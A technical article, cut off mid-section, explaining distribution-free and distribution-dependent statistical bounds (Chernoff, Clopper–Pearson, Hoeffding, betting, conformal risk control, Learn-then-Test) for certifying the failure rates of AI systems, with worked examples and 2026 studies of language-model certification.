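# Distribution-Free and Distribution-Dependent Bounds on the Risk of AI Systems

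## What is a bound on risk, and what does a cumulant generating function do in it?

A bound on risk is an upper limit on how badly a system performs on average, calculated from a finite number of observations and stated with a probability that it is correct. For example, a developer who wants to claim that an AI model gives dangerous answers to less than one in a hundred requests cannot test every request, so they have to infer the rate from a sample. Some bounds hold for any process that might have generated the data, while others use facts about that process, such as how widely the losses spread, to get a lower limit from the same tests. Both kinds rest largely on one argument, which grew out of Harald Cramér's work on insurance claims in the 1930s and Herman Chernoff's 1952 paper on hypothesis tests. The argument centers on the cumulant generating function, which summarizes how a random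 quantity varies around its average.

### Loss, risk and confidence

Suppose an evaluator tests an AI system $n$ times. Each test draws an input, runs the system on it and scores the output with a loss $\ell$, a number that is larger for worse outputs. If the test only checks whether the system failed, the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), a judge labels each response of a language model, and any label other than "safe and coherent" counts as 1. The average over repeated generations estimates the failure probability for one model, one prompt and one temperature (the setting that controls how random the outputs are). Other losses are graded, such as a harm score from 0 to 10 or the money an agent loses in an episode.

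The risk $L = \mathbb{E}[\ell]$ is the average loss over the whole distribution of possible tests. The empirical risk $\hat L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell_i$ is the average loss over the $n$ tests that the evaluator drew. Inferring $L$ from $\hat L$ requires an assumption about the sampling, usually that the tests are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.): they all come from the same distribution, and one result gives no information about another. Five hundred paraphrases of ten prompts do not meet that condition. The evaluator also has to choose the system before drawing the tests. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) explains that an inequality for one fixed predictor does not carry over to a predictor chosen using the same data.

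Even with perfect sampling, an evaluator may happen to draw tests on which the system does unusually well. A bound therefore takes the form "with probability at least $1-\delta$, the risk $L$ is at most $\hat L$ plus a margin", where $1-\delta$ is the confidence level. This probability is over the draw of the tests and is not the probability that this particular system is safe. If a hundred evaluators each certify a different system at $\delta = 5\%$, up to five of the certificates will be false on average, with no way to tell which ones. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems under risk regulation, concludes that regulators and legal frameworks must explicitly allow for this remaining probability of error.

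### What must be true, and what must be known

Whether a bound holds is one matter, and whether anybody can work out its value is another. The standard vocabulary mixes the two.

A distribution-free bound holds for every data distribution, usually provided that the draws are i.i.d. (or at least exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information) and the loss has a known range. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, call such bounds distribution-independent. They also note that one can always bound the risk with a validation set, meaning data kept apart from training. An evaluator with fresh tests has such a set.

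A bound is "data-dependent" if its value changes with the specific sample, which is how *Generalization Error Bounds via mth Central Moments of the Information Density* (2020) uses the term. A data-dependent bound can also be distribution-free. For example, with 100 tests of a yes-or-no failure and $\delta = 5\%$, the observed failure rate plus about 12 percentage points is both.

A bound is distribution-dependent if its validity or value depends on properties of the distribution that generated the data. For example, a margin that holds only if the variance of the loss is below 0.1 is easy to compute but may be false. A margin that includes the true variance in its formula may hold for every distribution, but an evaluator who does not know the variance cannot compute it. Bounds that contain such an unknown quantity are called oracle bounds. Alquier contrasts them with bounds that give a numerical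 certificate, for instance that the risk is at most 0.12 with probability at least 0.99. Oracle bounds give no such certificate, but they can show how close a learning method comes to the best available predictor and whether more data would help.

### From Markov's inequality to the rate function

The event to guard against is that the tests flatter the system by at least some amount $a$, so that $L - \hat L \ge a$. The derivation starts from Markov's inequality: a non-negative random variable $X$ reaches a level $c > 0$ with probability at most $\mathbb{E}[X]/c$. (If people in a town earn 1 on average, at most a tenth of them can earn 10 or more.) Used on the losses directly, Markov's inequality gives little, because it draws on nothing except an average. Chernoff's 1952 paper made standard a trick that Chernoff himself credited to Herman Rubin, which is to exponentiate first. For any $\lambda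 > 0$, the event $L - \hat L \ge a$ is the same event as $e^{n\lambda(L-\hat L)} \ge e^{n\lambda a}$, and Markov's inequality then gives

$$P(L-\hat L \ge a) \;\le\; e^{-n\lambda a}\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{n\lambda(L-\hat L)}\right].$$

Now independence comes in. Since $n(L-\hat L)$ is the sum of the terms $L-\ell_i$, its exponential is a product with one factor per test, and for independent draws the expectation of a product is the product of the expectations. The draws also share one distribution, so all $n$ factors are equal. The logarithm of a single factor is the cumulant generating function, or CGF:

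$$J(\lambda) = \ln \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{\lambda(L-\ell)}\right], \qquad\text{so that}\qquad P(L-\hat L \ge a) \le e^{-n(\lambda a - J(\lambda))}.$$

The name comes from the power series of $J$, whose coefficients are, up to sign and a factorial, the cumulants of the loss. The series begins with $\sigma^2\lambda^2/2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance, and the next term measures skew. For small $\lambda$, only the variance matters. As $\lambda$ grows, the exponential gives more weight to the tests with the lowest losses, so $J$ increasingly depends on how easily a system with a high average loss can produce a run of good results. If losses are never negative, $L-\ell$ cannot exceed $L$, so $J$ is finite whenever the risk is. Many texts use the opposite sign. Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019), in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, define the CGF of a variable $X$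 as $\ln \mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda(X-\mathbb{E}X)}]$, which for $X = \ell$ and positive $\lambda$ gives more weight to unusually high losses.

Every positive $\lambda$ gives a valid bound, so one may take the best. The largest achievable exponent is

$$I(a) = \sup_{\lambda>0}\,\big(\lambda a - J(\lambda)\big), \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad P(L-\hat L \ge a) \le e^{-nI(a)}.$$

The second formula is the Chernoff bound. The rate function $I$ is the Legendre transform of $J$. On a graph, $J$ is a convex curve that starts at the origin with zero slope, $\lambda a$ is a straight line of slope $a$, and $I(a)$ is the greatest height of the line above the curve. When losses vary little, the curve stays flat, the gap is large, and the probability of a misleading sample falls quickly as the sample size grows.

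To get a statement about the risk, set the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solve for $a$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L \;\le\; \hat L + I^{-1}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{n}\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}\right), \qquad I^{-1}(s) = \inf_{\lambda>0}\frac{J(\lambda)+s}{\lambda}.$$

For normally distributed losses, $J(\lambda)$ is exactly $\sigma^2\lambda^2/2$, the rate function is $a^2/(2\sigma^2)$, and the margin is $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)/n}$, so quadrupling the number of tests $n$ halves the margin.

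This bound holds for every distribution of non-negative losses with a finite average, but it is an oracle bound because evaluating it requires knowing $J$. *PAC-Chernoff Bounds* (Masegosa and Ortega, 2025) accordingly describes the rate function as an "oracle and distribution-dependent quantity".

*PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial* (Van Erven, 2014) arranges the same steps to show where knowledge of the distribution is needed. It defines a surrogate for the risk, $M_\lambda = -\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\mathbb{E}[e^{-\lambda\ell}]$. Markov's inequality and independence alone imply that $M_\lambda \le \hat L + \frac{1}{n\lambda}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, and the evaluator can compute the right-hand side without knowing anything about the distribution. But $M_\lambda$ is smaller than the risk $L$ by $J(\lambda)/\lambda$, because the exponential gives less weight to high losses.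 To bound the risk itself, the evaluator has to add $J(\lambda)/\lambda$ to the right-hand side or, if the CGF is unknown, replace it with an upper bound that some assumption guarantees. Hoeffding's inequality assumes that losses lie in an interval of width $C$. Then $J(\lambda) \le \lambda^2C^2/8$, the best choice of $\lambda$ is $4a/C^2$, and the bound becomes $e^{-2na^2/C^2}$.

### Cramér's theorem

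An upper bound might be far above the truth, and the derivation threw something away when it applied Markov's inequality. Cramér's theorem settles how much. For i.i.d. losses and a fixed $a > 0$,

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\; -\frac{1}{n}\ln P(L-\hat L \ge a) = I(a).$$

The actual probability of a misleading sample shrinks like $e^{-nI(a)}$, apart from factors that change more slowly than any exponential, so no other argument can improve the exponent if the CGF is correct.

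Cramér came to this from actuarial work. The central limit theorem gives a normal approximation for the sum of a large number $n$ of claims, but only for deviations on the scale of $\sqrt{n}$, and an insurer's ruin involves larger deviations, proportional to $n$. In *On a new limit theorem in probability theory* (1938, English translation 2018), Cramér showed that the probability of such a deviation equals $e^{-\alpha n}/\sqrt{n}$ times a series that tends to a positive constant. The exponent $\alpha$ is the Legendre transform of the CGF. The Chernoff bound lacks the factor $1/\sqrt{n}$. Cramér's proof required the distribution to have at least a part with a density. Repeated yes-or-no trials, the most common case in AI evaluation, fail this condition, as he acknowledged in a footnote. Chernoff relaxed the requirement. Cerf and Petit (2010), in *A short proof of Cramér's theorem in R*, prove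 the result for any i.i.d. real variables in a few pages. They combine the Markov argument above with a proof that the exponent cannot be larger.

### One hundred clean tests

For a yes-or-no failure with true rate $p$, everything is explicit. The CGF is $J(\lambda) = \lambda p + \ln(1-p+pe^{-\lambda})$. Write $q = p - a$ for the failure rate in the sample. Setting the derivative of $\lambda a - J(\lambda)$ to zero gives $\lambda = \ln\frac{p(1-q)}{q(1-p)}$, and substituting this back gives

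$$I(p-q) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a coin with failure probability $q$ from one with failure probability $p$. In general, the KL divergence of a distribution $\mu$ from a distribution $\nu$ is the average of $\ln(\mu/\nu)$ under $\mu$, measured in nats. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The larger the divergence, the smaller the Chernoff bound on the probability that a coin with failure rate $p$ produces a sample that looks like it came from rate $q$.

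If a system has a true failure rate of $p = 5\%$, the probability of seeing no failures in 100 independent tests is $0.95^{100}$, about 0.6%. At an observed failure rate of $q = 0$, the rate function equals $-\ln(1-p)$, so the Chernoff bound is $e^{100\ln 0.95} = 0.95^{100}$, which is the exact probability. The bound is exact because the best $\lambda$ is now infinite. In that limit, the exponential divided by its threshold value is 1 on a sample with no failures and 0 on every other sample, and Markov's inequality holds with equality for such a variable. Masegosa and Ortega prove more generally that the bound becomes exact at the largest possible deviation, when every observed loss is the minimum.

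Hoeffding's inequality, with $a = 0.05$ and $C = 1$, gives $e^{-0.5}$, or 61%. The next table extends the comparison to samples with a few failures, again for a true rate of 5%.

| Failures in 100 tests | True probability | Chernoff bound with the correct CGF | Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 61% |
| at most 1 | 3.7% | 8.4% | 73% |
| at most 2 | 11.8% | 29.7% | 84% |

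The Chernoff bound is no longer exact once there is a failure, but it stays within a factor of three. Hoeffding's inequality is off by a factor of a hundred in the first row, and because the error is in the exponent, it compounds with every further test. For this system, it takes 59 tests to bound the probability of no failures below 5% with the correct CGF, and 600 with Hoeffding's inequality. *Bounding the Black Box*, whose certification scheme uses Hoeffding's inequality, calls it "notoriously conservative" and warns that developers may have to retrain or abandon models that are safe enough.

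Most of the gap comes from variance. The ceiling $\lambda^2/8$ is the CGF of a normal variable with variance 1/4, which is the variance of a fair coin and the largest that a loss between 0 and 1 can have. At a failure rate of 5%, the loss has variance 0.0475. Using this variance in the normal formula reduces 61% to about 7%. The skew and higher cumulants account for the remaining drop to 0.6%.

Even so, 100 clean tests are not strong evidence about rarer failures. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which uses the same formula $(1-p)^n$, a model that produces a harmful output once in a thousand times has a 73.1% chance of giving no harmful answers to the 313 prompts of the StrongREJECT benchmark. This calculation already uses the correct CGF, so only more tests would strengthen the evidence.

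An evaluator does not know that the true rate is 5%, but for yes-or-no losses, any candidate value of $p$ determines the entire distribution and therefore the CGF. The evaluator can then reject each candidate that makes the observed sample too improbable. After 100 clean tests at $\delta = 5\%$, this rules out every rate above 3.0%, whereas Hoeffding's inequality rules out only those above 12.2%. This method does not work for graded losses, because the average does not determine the distribution. A risk of 0.05 may mean that every output has a loss of 0.05, in which case one test reveals it. It may also mean that one output in a million has a loss of 50,000 and the rest have none, in which case 100 tests come out clean 99.99% of the time.

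## What can test results guarantee when nothing is known about the distribution?

An evaluator who tests a finished system on fresh, independent inputs can bound its failure rate without knowing anything about the distribution those inputs came from. For example, 3,000 tests without a failure show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.1%. Graded losses allow bounds that are nearly as tight, provided the loss has a known maximum. However, the number of tests grows in inverse proportion to the rate that the evaluator wants to certify, and the bound covers only the average over the tested distribution. (An evaluator who can write down the input distribution in full has other methods available.)

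### Counting failures

In 1934, C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published the general form of the reasoning about 100 clean tests. After $k$ failures in $n$ tests, the evaluator rejects every failure rate at which $k$ or fewer failures would have a probability below $\delta$. The largest rate that survives is the Clopper–Pearson limit, which is the solution $p$ of

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,p^i(1-p)^{n-i} = \delta.$$

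The limit is too low only if the evaluator has rejected the true rate, which by construction happens with probability at most $\delta$. With no failures, the equation becomes $(1-p)^n=\delta$, so the limit is $1-\delta^{1/n}$. This is roughly $\ln(1/\delta)/n$, or about $3/n$ at 95% confidence.

After 3,000 tests with no failures, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1% at 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$, which is 2.2% for $\delta = 0.05$. The gap in the number of tests needed widens for rarer failures, because the Clopper–Pearson limit shrinks like $1/n$ when no test fails and Hoeffding's only like $1/\sqrt{n}$. Showing that the failure rate is at most one in a million requires about three million tests without a failure using Clopper–Pearson and 1.5 trillion using Hoeffding. If one test fails, Clopper–Pearson requires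 about 4.7 million tests.

A better formula would not help much, because, as *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) points out, the binomial test behind the Clopper–Pearson limit is the most powerful non-randomized test of its size. Knowing more about the shape of the distribution would not help either, since the failure rate alone determines that shape. A developer who cannot run three million tests must use another kind of evidence or make a weaker claim.

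### Graded losses

For graded losses between 0 and 1, the evaluator may reject a candidate risk only if the sample is improbable under every distribution with that average. (For a loss with a different known range, the evaluator rescales first.) Hoeffding's inequality uses nothing from the data except the average. The empirical Bernstein bound, which Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil published in 2009, also uses the observed variance $\hat\sigma^2$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

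$$L \;\le\; \hat L + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

The middle term resembles the margin for normally distributed losses, with the observed variance in place of the true one. The last term allows for the chance that the sample missed some rare high losses and so understates the variance. It shrinks like $1/n$, so it is negligible in large samples but dominant in small ones.

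Betting bounds use every individual loss. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) derives them from a game in which a gambler tries to refute the claim that the risk is at least $m$. The gambler starts with one unit of money, chooses a stake $\kappa \ge 0$ before each test, and multiplies their wealth by $1+\kappa(m-\ell_i)$ once the loss $\ell_i$ is known. Losses below $m$ increase the wealth. If the claim is true, each factor averages at most 1, so the expected wealth is at most 1, and by Markov's inequality the wealth reaches $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. The evaluator rejects every $m$ for which the wealth reaches $1/\delta$, and the largest remaining $m$ is the upper bound on the risk.

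This is the Chernoff argument with a factor that is linear in the loss instead of exponential. The factor's expectation depends only on the mean, which the claim under test specifies, so the evaluator does not need the CGF. The known range of the loss is used only to limit how much the gambler can stake without going into debt. According to *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023), the Hoeffding and Bernstein intervals are special cases of the same game with particular stakes.

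Betting also lets the evaluator stop testing at any time, as long as each stake depends only on earlier results. Ville's inequality, a stronger form of Markov's, limits the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches $1/\delta$. An evaluator who uses Clopper–Pearson must fix the number of tests in advance, because testing until the count looks good would invalidate the bound.

Norbert Gaffke proposed a still tighter bound in 2005, and Vlassis and Thomas first proved it valid for every distribution in 2026. The evaluator adds one imaginary test with the maximum loss, then computes a weighted average of the $n+1$ results, using random weights drawn uniformly from all the ways of dividing a total of one among them. The evaluator redraws the weights many times, and the bound at 95% confidence is the level that the average stays below in 95% of the draws. On yes-or-no data, the bound equals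 the Clopper–Pearson limit. Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026) show in *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* that it is never worse than the bound from betting with the best fixed stake, even if the gambler picks that stake after seeing the data.

The table gives the upper limits on the failure rate at 95% confidence after 3,000 yes-or-no tests.

| Bound | What it uses from the data | No failures | 30 failures (1%) |
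|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | average | 2.23% | 3.23% |
| Empirical Bernstein | average and variance | 0.29% | 1.78% |
| Betting, best fixed stake | every loss | 0.10% | 1.51% |
| Clopper–Pearson or Gaffke | every loss | 0.10% | 1.35% |

*Exact, narrow and fast* (Abraham, 2026) compared two-sided 95% intervals for losses of 0, ½ or 1 by enumerating every possible outcome. With 30 tests, the average width was 0.27 for Gaffke's interval, 0.32 for betting, 0.47 for Hoeffding and 0.85 for empirical Bernstein, whose last term is very large with so few tests. The textbook Student's t interval was slightly narrower than Gaffke's, at 0.25, but for some distributions it contained the true mean only 31% of the time.

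Ming and colleagues also prove that, as the sample grows, the width of Gaffke's interval approaches that of a normal approximation with the correct variance. So when the loss is bounded and the sample is large, not knowing the distribution makes the interval only slightly wider. Not knowing it matters more when the sample is small, or when the risk comes from rare events that even a large sample contains only a few times.

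### Using the tests to set a threshold

Many safety measures have a setting that trades usefulness against risk, such as the score at which a filter blocks an answer. If developers try many settings on the same tests and choose one from the results, some will look safe by luck, and a bound that assumes the system was fixed before testing no longer applies to the one they choose.

Conformal risk control handles this for losses that fall, or at least never rise, as the setting becomes more cautious. Let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the loss on test $i$ at setting $\theta$, where a higher $\theta$ means more caution, and let $B$ be the largest possible loss. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the lowest $\theta$ for which

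$$\frac{1}{n+1}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(\theta) + B\Big) \le \alpha.$$

The developer adds an imaginary test with the worst possible loss, then picks the least cautious setting that keeps the average loss at or below the target $\alpha$. The expected loss on the next input is then at most $\alpha$, provided that the most cautious setting always meets the target.

The proof compares the chosen setting $\hat\theta$ with one the developer could choose only if they already had the next input. Let $\theta'$ be the lowest setting at which the average loss over all $n+1$ cases, including the future one, is at most $\alpha$. The order of the cases does not affect $\theta'$, and under exchangeability the future case is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$. Its expected loss at $\theta'$ is therefore their average loss, which is at most $\alpha$. Since the developer assumed the largest possible loss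 for the future case, $\hat\theta$ is at least as cautious as $\theta'$. More caution never raises the loss, so the expected loss at $\hat\theta$ is also at most $\alpha$. For independent non-negative losses without fixed jumps, it is also at least $\alpha - 2B/(n+1)$, so the method is only slightly more cautious than necessary when $n$ is large.

If the loss can rise with more caution, the last step fails, and Angelopoulos and colleagues construct cases in which the expected loss comes arbitrarily close to $B$. In practice, a stricter filter can raise the error rate among the answers it lets through, because it may remove correct answers too. Replacing each loss with the highest loss at that setting or any more cautious one restores the guarantee but may force a very cautious choice. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with applying the same operation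 to the average loss, which produces a lower curve but lacks the correction for finite samples. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead splits the proof into two parts, showing first that falling losses make the procedure stable and then that stability implies risk control. Stable means roughly that leaving a case out of the calibration data does not raise the loss on that case. Procedures that are stable for some other reason can therefore have a guarantee too.

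*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) does not require falling losses. The method lists candidate settings in advance and tests, for each one, the hypothesis that its risk exceeds $\alpha$. Each test produces a p-value. If the hypothesis is true, the probability that the p-value falls below any given level $u$ is at most $u$. For losses between 0 and 1, the paper recommends the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value, which is the smaller of the Chernoff bound for a coin with failure rate $\alpha$ and $e \approx 2.72$ times the corresponding binomial probability.

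With $N$ candidates, the developer can require each p-value to be at most $\delta/N$, which is called the Bonferroni correction. Alternatively, they can fix an order in advance, test each setting at the full level $\delta$ and stop at the first one that fails. An unsafe setting can then be certified only if the first unsafe one in the order passes, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. With either method, there is a probability of at least $1-\delta$ that every certified setting has risk at most $\alpha$, so the developer may deploy any of them.

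The two guarantees differ in what they average over. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that the expectation in conformal risk control covers both the calibration data and the next input. A developer with an unlucky calibration set may therefore deploy a system with a risk well above $\alpha$, as long as the average over all possible calibration sets is at most $\alpha$. When Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 examples to set a threshold for finding polyps in medical images, with a target of 10% missed pixels, the average over 1,000 random splits was 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. Many individual splits must have exceeded 10%, though part of the spread is noise from measuring on only 781 test images. Learn-then-Test instead limits the share of calibration sets that lead to an unsafe system, which is more relevant to a developer who calibrates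 once and then serves millions of requests.

Learn-then-Test gives a stronger guarantee than conformal risk control but needs more data. With 100 yes-or-no tests and a target failure rate of 5%, conformal risk control accepts a setting with up to four failures. Learn-then-Test at $\delta=5\%$ accepts at most one, even with only one candidate, because a system with a true failure rate of 5% produces two or fewer failures 11.8% of the time, which exceeds $\delta$. With ten candidates and the Bonferroni correction, even zero failures is not enough, because such a system produces zero failures 0.6% of the time and the correction allows only 0.5%.

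### Certificates for language models in 2026

In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) studied how much such methods can certify in practice when a language model extracts names from text, fills in structured records, answers factual questions or classifies inputs. The system gives its answer if a confidence score exceeds a threshold and abstains otherwise. The goal was to keep the average loss among the answers given below a target $\alpha$ with 90% confidence. Although the title refers to conformal risk control, this is a Learn-then-Test guarantee, and Kotte's scan from strict to lenient thresholds is a fixed-order test.

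The study used six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, eight datasets and six confidence scores. Of the 716 configurations with strict targets, from 5% to 20%, Kotte could certify 51 with Hoeffding's inequality, 72 with empirical Bernstein and 80 with betting. No certified configuration exceeded its target on the held-out test data. With only a tenth of the data available for calibration, betting certified 4.2% of configurations, Bernstein 1.9% and Hoeffding 1.1%. The order changed at looser targets. With $\alpha = 30\%$, Hoeffding certified 42 of 179 configurations, betting 41 and Bernstein 35. Bernstein certified the fewest because the last term of its bound outweighed what it gained from the variance.

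Still, betting left almost 89% of the strict configurations without a certificate, and a tighter bound would not have certified most of them, because the models were wrong too often. Of the 628 configurations where the loss had a variance of at least 0.1, even betting certified only eight. Averaged over five of the models, the risk ranged from 3% for filling in records to 80% for one set of factual questions.

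Kotte derives how much abstention such a risk forces. Let $\mu$ be the average loss if the system answers everything, and let $p$ be the share of inputs that it does answer. The answered inputs contribute at most $\alpha p$ to $\mu$ if the system meets its target. The others contribute at most $1-p$, since no loss exceeds 1. Hence $\mu \le \alpha p + (1-p)$, and rearranging gives

$$1-p \;\ge\; \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

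To reach a 10% error rate on the inputs it answers, a model that is wrong 24% of the time must abstain on at least 15.6% of inputs, and one that is wrong 80.4% of the time must abstain on at least 78.2%. A system reaches this floor only if every input it declines would have had the maximum loss, so real confidence scores require more abstention. Kotte presents the floor as a limit on distribution-free methods, but the derivation doesn't assume that the distribution is unknown, so the floor also applies to a developer who knows everything about the data except which individual answers are wrong. The floor is also a weak constraint when failures are rare. To get from a failure rate of 2% to 0.1%, a system has to decline at least 1.9% of inputs, which may be acceptable. The difficulty is then finding a score that identifies the right inputs to decline.

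Another practical problem is that a procedure can meet its guarantee mostly by issuing no certificate. Balaji tested whether a score can tell correct from incorrect chains of reasoning on grade-school math problems, using seven open models with up to 8 billion parameters and about 37,000 graded solutions. Each model had only 67 to 158 problems for calibration, roughly as many as an expert could grade by hand. The main procedure applied the Clopper–Pearson limit to up to 20 candidate thresholds with a Bonferroni correction. For a target error rate of 10% at 90% confidence, it needs at least 51 accepted solutions to issue a certificate, even if none has an error.

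Balaji observes that a procedure with error probability $\delta$ only has to keep the probability of issuing a false certificate at or below $\delta$. If it issues a certificate with probability $P_{\text{fire}}$, the probability that an issued certificate is false can be as high as $\delta/P_{\text{fire}}$. In simulations with a known risk, the procedure issued a false certificate in at most 0.3% of calibration draws. But in one setting it issued certificates in only 0.4% of draws, and 69% of those were false. Most of the errors were mild, with the true risk typically exceeding the target by 4% to 12% of the target. Still, a regulator who sees only the certificates that developers submit cannot take "90% confidence" to mean that a submitted certificate has at least a 90% chance of being true. The regulator would also need to know how often the procedure issues no certificate.

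On the real data, Balaji set the target at three quarters of each model's overall error rate. The procedure issued a certificate in at most 10% of draws for 15 of the 21 combinations of model and score. A fixed-order version of Learn-then-Test, which starts at the first threshold where a certificate is realistically possible, raised the average share of accepted solutions from 5% to 16%.

In *C-SafeGen*, Kang, Chen and Li (2026) certify limits on how harmful a language model's responses are, rather than how incorrect. Their system checks each claim in a response with a guardrail model, a separate classifier that estimates whether text is unsafe, and regenerates the parts it flags. They compute a Hoeffding–Bentkus bound on the average risk, and in a second procedure they certify sets of configurations for a risk target of 10%. On two collections of harmful requests with adversarial suffixes,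 every certified configuration they tested stayed below the target.

However, the loss in this study is the guardrail's own estimate of the probability that a response is unsafe. Harmful text that the guardrail misclassifies as safe passes the filter and also counts as safe in the certificate. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certification depends heavily on the quality of such classifiers. They also write their main theorem as if it bounded the risk of an individual response, but the proof only bounds the average.

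### Assumptions behind the numbers

If the judge that labels the tests misses failures, a distribution-free bound can be wrong, and the test results will not show it. If the judge detects only half of all failures, 3,000 tests with no detected failures support an upper limit of 0.2% on the failure rate instead of 0.1%. If it misses one kind of failure completely, the tests cannot limit the rate of that kind. Running more tests does not solve this problem, but auditing the judge against careful human labels may help.

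Dependence between tests has a similar effect. Suppose the evaluator samples ten answers to each of 300 prompts. If the ten answers to a prompt always succeed or fail together, the 3,000 answers count as only 300 tests, and the upper limit on the failure rate when no failures are observed is 1% rather than 0.1%. Balaji avoids this by using only one solution per problem in each draw. Conformal risk control requires only exchangeability, but the proofs for Clopper–Pearson and Learn-then-Test use independence.

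The tests must also come from the distribution that the claim is about. Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, for example from one collection of factual questions to a harder one. The error rate among the answers exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 such transfers. The base risk on the new data was between 40% and 84%, so the systems would have had to abstain on at least a third to four fifths of inputs to meet the target. Kotte also tried a method that adjusts the threshold after each observed error, which also missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers. But the paper's update rule lowers the threshold after a bad answer, which lets more answers through, so this result is weak evidence against adaptive methods in general.

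Balaji's transfers to other benchmarks followed the same pattern. The error rate among accepted solutions exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 cases where the new task was harder than the target allowed, and in none of the other 27. A developer can also shift the distribution without changing the task. For one combination of model and score, the error rate among accepted solutions rose from 0.87 to 1.52 times the target when Balaji sampled 32 solutions per problem and kept the highest-scoring one. Methods for shifted data need assumptions or feedback that ordinary test results do not provide.

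### Unbounded losses

The bounds for graded losses all assume a known maximum, and this assumption is hard to drop. Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that no useful distribution-free bound exists on the mean of an unbounded variable. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, lists three conditions for this result: every distribution under consideration has a finite mean, every real number is the mean of one of them, and any mixture of two of them is also under consideration. Chen also extends the result to upper bounds on the mean of variables that are never negative, as losses usually are.

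A short argument in *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) shows why. Suppose a method reports a finite bound $U$ after 3,000 tests with zero loss. Now consider a system that has zero loss on all but 0.09% of inputs and a loss of $1{,}200\,U$ on the rest. Its risk is $1.08\,U$, so the bound is false whenever all 3,000 tests show zero loss. This happens with probability 6.7%, which exceeds the method's stated error limit of 5%. The same construction works for every finite $U$, so a valid method must report an infinite bound after 3,000 tests with zero loss, at least most of the time.

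The evaluator needs some limit on how much of the risk can come from rare, enormous losses. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) concludes from the theorem that estimating a mean is impossible unless an upper bound on some moment, such as the variance, is already known. The simplest such limit is a maximum loss, but it has to be realistic. After 3,000 clean tests, the best bound on the risk is 0.1% of the maximum. If the worst outcome of a request costs a billion dollars, the evaluator has shown only that the average cost per request is at most a million dollars. The evaluator can avoid this problem by making a different claim, for instance that at most 0.1% of requests cost more than a thousand dollars. This claim turns the graded loss back into a yes-or-no failure, so it doesn't limit how much the exceptions cost.

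### Individual inputs

A failure rate of 0.1% may mean that every request has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong, or that the system always fails for one user in a thousand. Users and regulators would often prefer a guarantee for each input. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) starts from the known result that exact guarantees of this kind are impossible without assumptions about the distribution.

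Inputs rarely repeat, which limits what testing can show about any particular one. Suppose one system fails at random on 1% of all requests, and another always fails on a scattered 1% of possible requests and never on the others. If no request occurs twice, both systems produce test data with the same distribution, so an evaluator cannot determine from any amount of testing whether a particular request is safe. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (2020) proves that valid intervals for the probability of an outcome at a given input do not shrink to zero width, however large the sample. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) reports that if the inputs vary continuously, any prediction method with a guarantee at a given input has to return a trivial answer. Avoiding these limits requires assuming that similar inputs have similar failure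 rates, which means knowing something about the distribution.

Without that assumption, an evaluator can still divide inputs into groups, such as languages or types of request, before testing and bound the average within each group. The number of tests then grows with the number of groups. With the Bonferroni correction, an evaluator needs about 6,000 tests per group, or 120,000 in total, all without a failure, to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1% in every one of 20 groups.

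## How much must be known about the losses?

For graded losses, the variance is usually the most useful thing to know beyond the range. In the example below, with 1,000 tests, knowing the variance shrinks the margin from 0.039 to 0.009. Knowing the entire distribution shrinks it to about 0.007 if failures are rare. Such knowledge usually has to come from outside the tests, because a sample can contradict an assumption about rare large losses but cannot confirm it.

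### Ceilings on the CGF

Suppose an evaluator runs $n = 1{,}000$ tests at $\delta = 5\%$ on a fixed system whose losses lie between 0 and 1 and have variance $\sigma^2 = 0.01$. The Chernoff margin is the smallest value of $(J(\lambda)+s)/\lambda$ over positive $\lambda$, where $s = \frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{\delta} \approx 0.003$. An evaluator who does not know $J$ needs an upper bound on it, and a higher bound gives a larger margin.

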